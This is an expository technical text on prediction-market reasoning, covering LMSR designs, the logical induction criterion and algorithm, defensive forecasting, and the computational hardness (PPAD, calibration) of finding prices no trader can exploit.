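|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSR with a tournament network | Winners of games, including conditional bets | Full | b(n − 1) ln 2 for n teams | Polynomial in n |
| LMSR with a decomposable network | Events within one linked group | Full | b ln N | Exponential only in the size of the largest group |
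| LMSR on an event hierarchy | Totals with preset weights | Full | b ln N | Polynomial in the number of events and the size of their values |
| LMSR tree | Intervals of one number | Full | b ln N | log N |
| Linked LMSRs at several resolutions | Intervals of one number | Full | Constant, if b shrinks fast enough | log N |
| LMSR with range queries | Ranges of d numbers at once | Full | b ln N | N^(1−1/d) |
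| Relaxed convex market | One horse beats another | Conditions on pairs and threes of horses | λn(n − 1)/16 for n horses, with the quadratic R | Polynomial in n |
| Constraint generation | Almost any logical combination | Only the constraints that the program checks | Bounded, if b shrinks for complicated tickets | Fast quotes, with arbitrage removal done separately |
| Integer programming | Almost any logical combination | Full | Bounded | Practical in one large test, exponential in the worst case |
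| Constant log utility | Any | Full, if computed exactly | C₀ | #P-hard in general, with a fast approximation for intervals |

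## Logical induction: a market that no efficient trader can exploit

Every market design so far begins with a set of possible outcomes that the operator can describe in advance. For mathematical claims, nobody can do this without proving theorems, and the prices are meant to be useful before the proofs are found. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no efficient trader can make unlimited money from the prices while taking limited risk, not that the prices be coherent on any particular day. They prove that a computer program can produce such prices and that the prices become coherent in the long run.

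*Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces logical induction after discussing programs that act on proofs. For those programs, a statement is either proved within the time allowed or it is not. Logical induction also assigns prices to statements that have not yet been proved or disproved.

### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

The reasoner publishes a new price list every day. Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence φ is true. A *market* is the whole sequence of lists, and a program must be able to compute it. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Writing the prices down distinguishes what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time.

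Proved sentences come from a *deductive process*, which publishes a finite list of them each day and never withdraws one. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. On day n, the process publishes every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

A *world* marks every sentence as true or false. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes all the published sentences true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and a 3 stays plausible until the published sentences rule it out, because neither claim is literally the negation of the other. The definition is deliberately weak because a program can use truth tables to check whether an assignment to finitely many sentences is plausible, but no program can decide in general whether such an assignment is consistent with arithmetic.

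### Traders and exploitation

A *trader* is a program that writes a trading strategy each day, with its running time on day n bounded by a fixed polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day's and gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Orders of any size go through at the posted price. The formula's only operations are addition, multiplication, maximums and a restricted kind of division. These are all continuous, so a tiny change in the prices can't cause a jump in the order.

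If traders' orders did not have to vary continuously with prices, some sentences would have no safe price. Consider the sentence "This sentence's price today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise would profit at every price, because the sentence is true in the first case and false in the second. A trader whose orders vary continuously, buying at low prices and selling at high ones, must do neither at some price in between.

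Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one ticket a day, and the proof appears on day 10. Until then, the tickets are worthless in some plausible world, so by day 9 the trader has $4.50 at risk. On day 10 it owns ten tickets that cost $5 and are worth $10 in every plausible world. Each later day adds another 50 cents of profit. This counts as exploitation because the trader's profit grows without limit, though it never risked more than $4.50.

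In the general definition, a trader *exploits* the market if the values of its cash and tickets, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

A trader can profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, spending $5. If the deductive process later publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if the axioms never settle φ or ψ individually.

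The criterion is weaker than de Finetti's in that it ignores bookies that compute too slowly and tolerates a finite loss. But it also forbids some exploitation that de Finetti's allows, because a trader can exploit the market without a guaranteed profit, as long as its losses are limited in every plausible world and its gains are unlimited across some of them.

Polynomial time is a convenient limit on the traders. The theory would also work with a smaller class, such as traders that run in linear time, but the prices would then have weaker guarantees. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also uses restricted classes of traders to define how exploitable a language model's stated probabilities are.

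### Prices that leave a trader nothing to gain

Suppose the only trader in the market buys 0.8 − p shares of φ when the price is p dollars. At 50 cents it would buy 0.3 shares, and at 90 cents it would sell 0.1. Given this strategy, a market maker can set the price at 80 cents, which matches the trader's own estimate of φ's probability, so the trader makes no trades and gains nothing.

If a second trader buys 0.4 − p shares, the combined order is 1.2 − 2p, which is zero at 60 cents. At that price, the first trader buys 0.2 shares from the second. The first trader gains 8 cents from the second if φ is true and loses 12 cents to it if φ is false. Over many such sentences, money moves to the trader with the better opinions. Once the other trader has used up its budget, it can no longer affect the price.

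An arbitrage trader can profit without estimating how likely φ is. Let q be the price of "not φ", and suppose the trader buys 1 − p − q shares of each ticket. If the prices are 50 and 30 cents, it buys 0.2 shares of each for a total of 16 cents and is sure to collect 20. It stays idle only when the two prices add up to $1, and any such pair will do, whether 80 and 20 cents or 50 and 50.

Put this trader in a market with the one that values φ at 80 cents. The combined orders are:

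- for φ: (0.8 − p) + (1 − p − q)
- for "not φ": 1 − p − q

Both are zero only when φ costs 80 cents and "not φ" costs 20. Neither trader's strategy includes an estimate of what "not φ" is worth, yet together the strategies determine its price. Garrabrant and colleagues think this division of labour is one reason the theory works. A trader only has to find one kind of mistake in the prices, whereas each expert in Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which inspired this one, has to predict the data.

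Some traders buy or sell at every price. If a trader buys one share of φ whatever the price, the market maker can post a price of $1, at which the share can't make a profit. If a trader sells whatever the price, the market maker can post a price of zero.

With many sentences and complicated strategies, it isn't obvious that suitable prices exist. The proof uses a rule for adjusting them:

new price of φ = old price + number of shares of φ the trader would buy

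Selling counts as buying a negative number, and the rule replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Adding a price to a quantity makes no economic sense, but the rule is continuous and turns any list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, it must leave at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world.

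### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm has three parts. MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader, TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one, and Budgeter limits each trader's losses so that they can be combined safely.

MarketMaker approximates the fixed point, since the exact prices might not be fractions that a program can write down. On day n it tries all possible price lists in turn until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world, plausible or not. The permitted gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than $1 however long the market runs, so the trader can't exploit the market.

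The tolerance shrinks quickly. For the trader that buys 0.8 − p shares, MarketMaker can set the price at any whole number of cents from 70 to 83 on day 5, but by day 10 the price has to be between about 79.5 and 80.1 cents. For the arbitrage trader, the two prices must add up to within a tenth of a cent of $1 by day 10.

Combining traders is harder because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. Budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. Suppose b is 5, and in some plausible world the trader has already lost $3. Today's order could lose another $4 in that world, but only $2 of the budget is left, so Budgeter halves the whole order. It calculates this fraction for every plausible world and scales the order by the smallest one. If the trader's own strategy has already lost the full b dollars in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter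 stops it from trading again. Budgeter doesn't change the orders of a trader whose losses would never have reached b dollars.

TradingFirm has to list all the efficient traders, but no program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. TradingFirm therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and treats each pair as a trader. It runs each program for the number of steps its polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trade. Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many are active at once.

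No single budget suits every trader, so the firm runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds the results. There are infinitely many budgets, but on any given day, large enough budgets don't affect a trader's orders, so the program can treat all the copies with those budgets as one.

Each day's prices then come from setting MarketMaker against the firm:

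Pₙ = MarketMaker(TradingFirm(P₁, …, Pₙ₋₁), P₁, …, Pₙ₋₁)

To see that no efficient trader exploits these prices, suppose that one did:

1. Its losses are limited, so some budget b never restricts it, and the copy with that budget also exploits the market.
2. The firm makes a fixed fraction, 2^(−k−b), of that copy's trades. A fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.
3. All the other copies together can cost the firm at most Σ b × 2^(−k−b), summed over every k and b, which is $2. So the firm exploits the market too.
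4. But MarketMaker never lets the firm gain as much as $1, which is a contradiction.

The same calculation limits what any one trader can make. Since the firm gains less than $1 and its other copies lose at most $2, trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars after it joins. For the twentieth trader on the list, with a budget of $5, this limit is about $100 million.

### What happens in the limit

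The guarantees follow from the criterion, so they hold for any logical inductor, not just this algorithm. Each is usually proved by describing a trader that could exploit the market if the guarantee failed.

For example, the price of each sentence must eventually settle. If it kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy one ticket at each low and sell it at the next high. To count as exploiting the market, the trader has to limit its holdings. One that bought 10, 100 and then 1,000 tickets in successive cycles, and so on, would profit every time, but its risk would have no limit.

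The prices converge to a coherent set of values. Every theorem's price approaches $1, and the price of every sentence the axioms refute approaches $0. If the axioms prove that φ and ψ can't both be true, the price of "φ or ψ" approaches the sum of their prices. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that these conditions are enough for the limiting prices to agree with a probability distribution over consistent worlds.

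If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price settles strictly between zero and $1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one ticket for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It could keep buying tickets forever without spending more than $1 in total. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which all those tickets pay. The trader may never be paid, but the definition of exploitation counts these possible gains.

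### Learning before the proofs arrive

A simple program can price theorems correctly in the limit by starting every sentence at $0 and raising its price to $1 when a proof appears. A logical inductor does better because its prices can become accurate before a proof appears.

Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no proof from the axioms shows that it always will. For any particular input n, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, which could take centuries, but writing the sentence down takes almost no time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write out, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are.

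If prices were below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one of these tickets, wait for the proof, collect at least a cent of profit, and start again. The trader never holds more than one ticket still awaiting proof, so its risk is limited. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one.

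Prices also come to fit the logical relations between sentences before anyone knows which sentences are true. In the example, exactly one of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true for each input. The sum of the day-n prices of these sentences for input n approaches $1 as n grows, even if finding out which ticket pays takes centuries. The same holds for other linear relations, provided that an efficient program can list them. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about $3.

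For some sequences of claims, the best available forecast is a frequency. One example is a sequence of claims that certain digits of π are 7s, where the positions grow so fast that nobody can calculate the nth digit in the sequence by day n. If no efficient method can pick out a subset of these claims that is true more or less than a tenth of the time, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. This is the sensible price that de Finetti's standard ruled out. The guarantee applies to the sequence as a whole and doesn't determine the price on a given day of a ticket on a particular digit, such as the 87,653rd.

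*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes logical induction as inductive reasoning, because its probabilities depend on which algorithms have done well so far. The paper instead aims to estimate a quantity by deductive reasoning from arguments about that quantity. A logical inductor might price a bet on the value of a digit of π at 10 cents because traders who priced such bets differently lost money, without any argument for why the digits should be evenly spread.

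### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are true. A logical inductor is well calibrated in the long run if the frequency of true claims converges.

The fraction of claims that turn out true might not stay close to their prices. Suppose the first claim depends on whether one remote digit of π is even, the next 10 claims all depend on a second digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on. A reasoner who can't calculate these digits should price every claim at 50 cents. But if the tenth group turns out to be true, that is a billion true claims in a row. A long enough run of false ones may follow and bring the fraction back down. In such cases the criterion guarantees only that the overall fraction keeps coming back close to the prices, and it can be far from them in between.

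Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80% claims come true too rarely can rate some claims it is sure of at 80% to raise the average. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the stronger result that no efficient method of selecting claims can find a set on which the prices are too high or too low on average, again provided that the frequencies settle. If the selected claims are far enough apart for a program to work out each answer before the next price is due, the average error goes to zero even if the frequencies don't settle.

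### Prices for sentences about the market

Arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that sets the prices, so some sentences are about the market itself. An example is the claim that the price of φ on day 100 will be between 60 and 70 cents. As an efficiently listed sequence of such claims continues, the price of each claim on the day it describes gets closer to $1 if the claim is true and to zero if it is false, except when the price it describes is very close to one of the stated limits.

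That exception protects the market from paradox. Suppose the nth sentence in a sequence is "my price on day n is below 80 cents". The prices approach 80 cents and get so close that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on. A person would be in a similar position if a friend with a perfect brain scanner asked them how likely this claim was: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." The claim would be false if they became confident in it and true if they came to doubt it.

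In the long run, today's price for a sentence is also close to its expected price on a chosen later day, according to the market's own forecasts. If those forecasts showed the price rising, it would already be higher.

Kurt Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A logical inductor based on its axioms comes close to certainty that no contradiction has a proof of fewer than a million symbols, or a trillion, or any other number that a program can calculate from the day's date. But the price of the unrestricted claim "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below $1 for ever, because the axioms don't settle it. Gaifman proposed that belief in a true generalisation should approach certainty as confirmed examples accumulate. No computable method can do this for every generalisation and also be coherent in the limit.

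Most of these results hold only after some unspecified day, which no program can calculate in general, and they allow any mistakes before then. Someone could take a logical inductor and set every price on day 23 to zero, and the result would still be a logical inductor. Even without such interference, the prices on a particular day can be absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 while ψ alone costs 1 cent, so the probability of φ given ψ would be 1,200%. They cap such ratios at 100% and prove that the capped conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory that has ψ as an extra axiom.

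### Coherence by formula and coherence by arbitrage

The LMSR and a logical inductor both quote a price for every ticket they cover, but their prices become coherent in different ways.

| | LMSR | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Events defined on a fixed set of outcomes | Every sentence of a formal language |
| Source of the logical relations | The operator's description of the outcomes | Published proofs and the patterns that traders use |
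| Traders | Anyone who places an order | Every polynomial-time program, simulated |
| How the program sets prices | From the shares traders hold | By a search for prices at which the combined traders gain almost nothing |
| Coherence | At every moment | In the limit, and approximately before then for relations that an efficient program can list |
| Limit on losses | b ln N to all traders combined, with N equally priced outcomes | Finite for each efficient trader, with no common limit |

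A logical inductor relies on its traders for both information and coherence, whereas the LMSR needs them only for information because its formula keeps prices coherent. A logical inductor could make the racecourse agent's mistake with three related sentences, and a trader in the firm would take 10 cents from it each time. Given the twentieth trader's limit of about $100 million, the inductor could make this mistake roughly a billion times before it had to stop.

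The market that Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock designed for US elections also removes contradictions by trading, but only the kinds its designers chose to look for, whereas TradingFirm eventually includes every polynomial-time method of finding contradictions.

This generality makes the algorithm extremely slow, and two of its steps take exponential time. Budgeter has to find a trader's worst loss over all plausible worlds, and with 30 sentences there can be about a billion combinations of true and false to check. The auctioneer who matches bets has the same kind of problem. MarketMaker is slow because it tries price lists one after another until it finds one that works. Even if it considered only whole cents, 30 sentences would have about 10⁶⁰ possible lists. It also has to consider every combination of true and false, but these don't have to be plausible, so it could find the trader's largest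 gain by taking the better result for each ticket separately.

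## The computing cost of prices that no trader can beat

The logical induction algorithm finds each day's prices by trying one list of prices after another. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a suitable list exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. A fast method for finding the price of a single event predates logical induction.

### One event and one bettor

In 2005 Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed *defensive forecasting*. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain every day, and a sceptic bets against it. The forecaster chooses each probability so that the sceptic can't gain from the bet, whatever the weather. As in logical induction, the bet has to vary continuously with the price, which here is the announced probability.

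*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a simple procedure. The forecaster says 100% if the sceptic would still buy tickets at $1, and 0% if the sceptic would still sell them at $0. Otherwise, the sceptic's order is zero at some price in between, which the forecaster can find by bisection.

Suppose it rained on five of the ten days when the forecaster said 30%, and on six of the ten days when the forecaster said 70%. That is two more wet days than forecast in the first group and one fewer in the second. A sceptic who bets on these errors continuing might buy two tickets at 30 cents and sell one at 70 cents, with the order changing linearly at prices in between. At 50 cents the sceptic would buy half a ticket, so the forecaster tries 60 cents, where the sceptic would sell a quarter of a ticket. The price at which the sceptic would neither buy nor sell is about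 56.7 cents. Each further trial halves the range, so twenty trials narrow it by a factor of about a million.

The forecaster does not need a theory of the weather. Perdomo and Recht show that against sceptics who base their bets on past errors, the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T days, even if an adversary picks the weather after seeing each forecast. But the quality of the forecasts depends on how demanding the sceptic is. If the sceptic checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain, the forecaster can pass by forecasting 100% after a rainy day and 0% after a dry one.

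### Several events at once

Bisection relies on there being only one price to adjust. With two tickets, the order for each can depend on both prices. Let p be the price of φ and q the price of ψ, and suppose a trader's orders are:

- for φ: q − 1/2
- for ψ: 1/2 − p

Both are zero only when each ticket costs 50 cents. A market maker who adjusts one price at a time won't find these prices. If q is 60 cents, the trader buys φ at any price, so the only safe price for φ is $1. The trader then sells ψ at any price, so q has to be zero. The trader now sells φ, so p has to be zero. The trader then buys ψ, so q has to be $1, and the cycle repeats.

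These orders come from the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If p and q are the players' probabilities of showing heads, each order is proportional to what one player would gain by showing heads instead of tails. The prices at which the trader can't profit are the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of probabilities at which neither player could gain by changing only their own.

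The same translation works for any number of players with two actions each, if every player's payoff is a sum over pairs of players. Each player is assigned a ticket whose price, p, is the probability that the player chooses the first action. The trader orders F of these tickets, where F is the player's average gain from choosing the first action over the second. If F is positive, the trader makes at most F(1 − p) on that ticket, which is what the player would gain by switching to the first action for certain. If F is negative, the trader's maximum profit and the player's gain from switching to the second action for certain are both −Fp. The trader's largest possible profit over all combinations of true and false tickets is therefore the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone.

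On day n, the logical induction algorithm has to bring that profit down to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. A fast program that could do this for every permitted trader would quickly find near-equilibria of all these games.

### Problems that always have a solution

Finding a Nash equilibrium is in the complexity class PPAD ("polynomial parity argument on directed graphs"). In an MIT lecture, Daskalakis motivates the class with the theorems of Nash, Brouwer and Sperner, which guarantee that a solution exists without giving a quick way to find it.

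PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to End of Line, which Pietrzak, Kamath and colleagues summarise in *Cryptographic Hardness of PPAD via Non-Interactive Arguments*. The problem has 2ᵐ points, each with at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out. The arrows aren't listed, but two small circuits compute the next and previous point for any point. One known point has an arrow out and none in, and the task is to find any other point where a line starts or ends. There must be one, because the line from the known point can't revisit a point and can't go on for ever. But that line may pass through as many as 2ᵐ points before it ends.

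A fixed point can be found by following a line to its end. In a market with two tickets, the possible price pairs form a square, which can be cut into tiny triangles. Each corner of a triangle is coloured red, blue or yellow according to the direction in which Brouwer's rule would move the prices there. A triangle with all three colours contains prices that the rule hardly moves. The search for one enters the square through an edge with one red end and one blue end, then leaves each triangle through its other red-and-blue edge. A triangle lacks such an exit only if its third corner is yellow, so the search ends at a triangle with all three colours. With many tickets, the line can pass through exponentially many cells.

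PPAD problems are probably not NP-hard. If deciding whether a formula can be satisfied reduced to finding a fixed point, then the fixed point for a formula with no solution would be a short, checkable proof that it has none. Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026), in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, point out that NP would then equal co-NP, which few theorists expect. If P equaled NP, every PPAD problem would be easy, because a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Believing that PPAD is hard therefore requires assuming more than P ≠ NP.

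Much of the evidence for that belief comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen results showing that PPAD is hard if some cryptographic problem is. The early ones relied on strong assumptions about hiding how a program works. A 2026 result by Arka Rai Choudhuri uses the short integer solution problem, a standard lattice problem, and doesn't need public-key encryption.

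### PPAD after the results of 2026

The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis did not change PPAD's standing. Theorists also use a PPAD version of the hypothesis, which says that End of Line takes nearly exponential time in the size of the two circuits. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the new algorithms don't directly contradict this version, because its original wording already allowed for speedups of this size.

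Two other results from 2026 strengthen the case for hardness. In one, Fleming and colleagues proved that PPAD is hard on average in the random oracle model, where everyone can look up values of the same random function. A method that looks up only polynomially many values has a negligible chance of solving their problem instances, however much computation it does. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but a real program has to replace the random function with a formula, which a solver could analyse. It is still unknown whether standard cryptographic assumptions can replace the oracle.

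The other result concerns approximation. Aviad Rubinstein had proved that finding near-equilibria of pairwise games is PPAD-hard at some fixed precision, even if each player has two actions and interacts with only three others. OpenAI has now proved a conjecture called PCP for PPAD. As Deng and colleagues explain, earlier work had shown that this conjecture implies the problem is PPAD-hard even if a small fixed fraction of the players may be far from their best choice. It is therefore PPAD-hard to find market prices at which the trader's largest possible profit averages less than some small constant per ticket. Relaxing the algorithm's tolerance from 2⁻ⁿ dollars to a small fixed sum per ticket would not make the general search easy.

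### From calibrated forecasts to equilibria

A forecaster that aims only for calibration may still face this search. Hazan and Kakade (2012) proved in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* that one natural form of calibration is also as hard as finding equilibria.

A forecaster that follows a fixed rule can't be calibrated in the ordinary sense against every sequence of outcomes. For example, if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, it rains on every day with a forecast of 40%. *Weak calibration* spreads each forecast over nearby marks on a grid, so that a forecast of 43% counts 70% towards the 40% mark and 30% towards the 50% mark. The forecaster can then alternate between 49.9% and 50.1%, and the errors almost cancel. This smoothing serves the same purpose as requiring traders' orders to be continuous.

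Deterministic forecasters can achieve weak calibration, but they may not be able to do so quickly. Let d be the number of possible outcomes each day and ε the spacing of the grid. Suppose that for every ε, a deterministic forecaster could reduce its average calibration error to some fixed power of ε, in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Hazan and Kakade proved that a randomized algorithm could then solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time.

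Their reduction turns such a forecaster into a program for finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player has d actions, and the forecaster predicts which of the d² pairs of actions will occur.

1. The forecaster announces a probability for every pair.
2. The program works out what this forecast implies about each player separately. It shifts those probabilities slightly at random, then finds each player's best reply to the forecast for the other.
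3. It reports the two replies to the forecaster as the day's outcome, and returns to step 1.
4. After T days, it picks one of the days at random and a grid mark near that day's forecast. Its answer is the pair of mixed strategies that the players would use in reply to that mark.

Step 2 needs the random shifts because a tiny change in the forecast can make a player's best reply jump from one action to another. Averaging over the shifts makes the replies vary smoothly, so all forecasts near a mark p lead to about the same mixture of replies. On days with those forecasts, the pairs of actions occur about as often as the players' replies to p imply. If the forecaster is calibrated, the pairs also occur about as often as p predicted. So p nearly matches the players' replies to it, and each player is giving a nearly best reply to the other.

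In matching pennies, suppose the forecast gives the first player a 70% chance of showing heads and the second a 50% chance. The second player wants the coins to differ and so almost always shows tails, which makes the 50% forecast wrong. Only a forecast near 50% for both players produces outcomes that match it.

With probability above 1/2, the answer is an equilibrium to within 22dε^(1/3) plus four times the bound on calibration error. If each player has ten actions, the grid spacing must be about 10⁻¹⁰ to reduce the first term to a tenth of the payoff range. This spacing is extremely fine, but it is acceptable in complexity theory because 1/ε grows only polynomially with d.

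The argument depends on this fine precision. Golowich (2026) explains in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* that finding a two-player equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks as a power of the game's size. At a fixed error, an exhaustive search over simple strategies takes about N^(log N) steps for N actions, with a constant in the exponent that depends on the error. When payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the permitted error is about 0.31, the algorithm in Li and Li's *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026) takes only polynomial time. Hazan and Kakade's theorem therefore doesn't rule out fast forecasters of modest precision, and it doesn't apply to forecasters that use randomness.

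### Drawing the forecast at random

Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, gives a forecaster that becomes calibrated in the ordinary sense, with an average error of at most ε, after about d^(1/ε²) days, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. For any fixed ε, this is polynomial in d, whereas every earlier method needed exponentially many days. Each day's computation takes roughly d steps.

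The forecaster keeps records over time windows of many lengths. Each day it picks one length at random and announces how often each outcome has occurred so far in the current window of that length. These forecasts can be badly wrong. For example, if the first month is all rain, the second all sun and the third all snow, past frequencies are a poor guide to the next month. But each month is then easier to predict than the whole season, so shorter windows do better. Peng measures this with entropy, which starts no higher than ln d and falls whenever the shorter windows differ much from one another. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the forecasts can't be bad at many lengths at once. With about ln d/ε² lengths, the average error is about ε.

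Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced the number of days to d^(O(1/ε)), using a rule that gives less weight to older outcomes and forecasts. With 1,000 outcomes, an error of 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the older grid methods need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ days, Peng's needs 10³⁰⁰ and the new one needs 10³⁰, all of which are impractical. Peng also proved that the number of days must grow at least as fast as roughly d^(log(1/ε)), so no method can be polynomial in both d and 1/ε. At the precision that Hazan and Kakade's reduction requires, even a randomized forecaster needs more than polynomially many days.

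Randomness helps because it removes the need for a fixed point. In the matching-pennies market, adjusting one price at a time cycled the prices through four pairs without ever settling: both tickets at $1, only φ at $1, both at zero, and only ψ at $1. If the market maker instead draws one of these pairs at random, each with probability 1/4, and the trader responds to the prices drawn, the trader's profit averaged over the four pairs is exactly zero, whichever of φ and ψ are true.

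This works only if the truth of φ and ψ doesn't depend on which pair the market maker draws. In Hazan and Kakade's reduction, the players reply to the forecast, so with a randomized forecaster their replies would depend on the draw and the guarantee would no longer apply. The guarantee also doesn't apply to sentences about a market's own posted prices, because their truth depends on the draw too.

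Fishelson and Mohri's method can also forecast d yes-or-no events at once, such as rain in each of d cities, and needs d^(O(1/ε)) days to do so. It groups days that have the same list of forecasts and checks each city's forecast within each group. Forecasting every combination of wet and dry cities would involve 2ᵈ outcomes, and the number of days needed would again be exponential in the number of cities.

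Fixed precision also makes it easier to grade a forecaster. One measure of miscalibration is the average change needed to make a set of forecasts perfectly calibrated. In *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, Qiao (2026) proved that computing this measure exactly is NP-hard in general, because it involves choosing the best way to group the cases. Qiao also proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it to any fixed error.

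### Why an inductor must be slower than its traders

The PPAD results are about finding one day's prices, and they depend on unproved assumptions. A separate argument shows, without such assumptions, that a logical inductor's prices can't be computed in polynomial time.

Suppose that some program could compute the price of any sentence on day n in time polynomial in n. Each day has its own sentence "This sentence's price today is below 50 cents", and a trader can bet on these sentences as follows:

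1. Compute today's price of today's sentence by running the market's program.
2. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true, so buy one ticket. Otherwise it is false, so sell one.
3. Make no further bets until the deductive process has settled this one, then start again.

Every bet wins at least 50 cents. The deductive process eventually settles each bet, because arithmetic can prove what a program outputs by working through its steps. Until then, the trader has at most 50 cents at risk, and it never has more than one bet open. Its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market.

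The rule that orders must vary continuously with prices doesn't stop this trader, because it calculates the price before writing its strategy and then submits a fixed order, "buy one" or "sell one", that doesn't vary with the price. Ordinary traders can't do this because they run out of time before they can tell whether the price will be above or below 50 cents. Making prices slow to compute on most days wouldn't stop this trader either. If they were quick to compute on every thousandth day, it could bet only on those days.

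A proof that P equals NP would not give a polynomial-time logical inductor, even though it would make fixed points easy to find. The algorithm's trading firm keeps admitting traders with larger polynomial time limits, and their total running time eventually exceeds any fixed polynomial. The same reasoning applies to other time limits, since a market loses to any trader that has time to compute its prices. But the market doesn't have to be much slower than its traders. Some auction-based agents need only slightly more time than the bettors they run.

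### No deadline for believing a theorem

The price of every theorem approaches $1, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function bounds how long this takes. More computing time would therefore not let anyone say when the prices become reliable.

Such a bound could be used to solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Suppose that for any sentence and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, we could calculate a deadline after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. For the sentence "this program eventually stops", we could then run two searches at the same time. In one, we would run the program and wait for it to stop. In the other, we would calculate the deadlines for 90 cents, 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on, and look for a day after one of these deadlines when the price is below the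 corresponding level.

If the program stops, its run is a proof of the sentence, so the price never misses a deadline and the first search succeeds. If the program never stops, the sentence isn't a theorem, as long as the axioms prove only true claims of this kind. Its price then settles below $1 and must eventually miss a deadline, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches always succeeds, and from which one it is, we can tell whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program.

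This is compatible with the inductor's ability to learn theorems before their proofs appear, because that guarantee sets no deadline for prices to pass 99 cents.

### Inductors for stronger traders

The number of days also depends on how much computing counts as one day's work. A logical inductor that withstands polynomial-time traders can be turned into a new market that publishes only the inductor's lists for days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The new market's list for day 20 is the old market's list for day 1,048,576. If the deductive process is sped up in the same way, so that by day n it has published everything the old one published by day 2ⁿ, the new market withstands exponential-time traders, whose running time on day n is at most a fixed power of 2ⁿ.

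To prove this, suppose that an exponential-time trader could exploit the new market. A trader in the old market could copy its orders, trading only on days 2, 4, 8 and so on. Day n in the new market corresponds to day 2ⁿ in the old one, so a running time that is a fixed power of 2ⁿ is polynomial in the old day number, and the copy would be a polynomial-time trader. The copy would hold the same tickets at the same prices. New theorems published between its trading days could only rule out worlds, so its losses would stay limited while its gains grew without limit. The copy would therefore exploit the old market, which no polynomial-time trader can do.

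The new market learns more per day only because it does far more computing per day. By the same diagonal argument, computing its prices must take longer than exponential time. Publishing even fewer of the lists would give markets that withstand still stronger traders. No computable market can withstand every computable trader, because some trader always has enough time to run the market's pricing program before trading.

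## Cheaper market-style reasoners: wealth-weighted bettors and auctions

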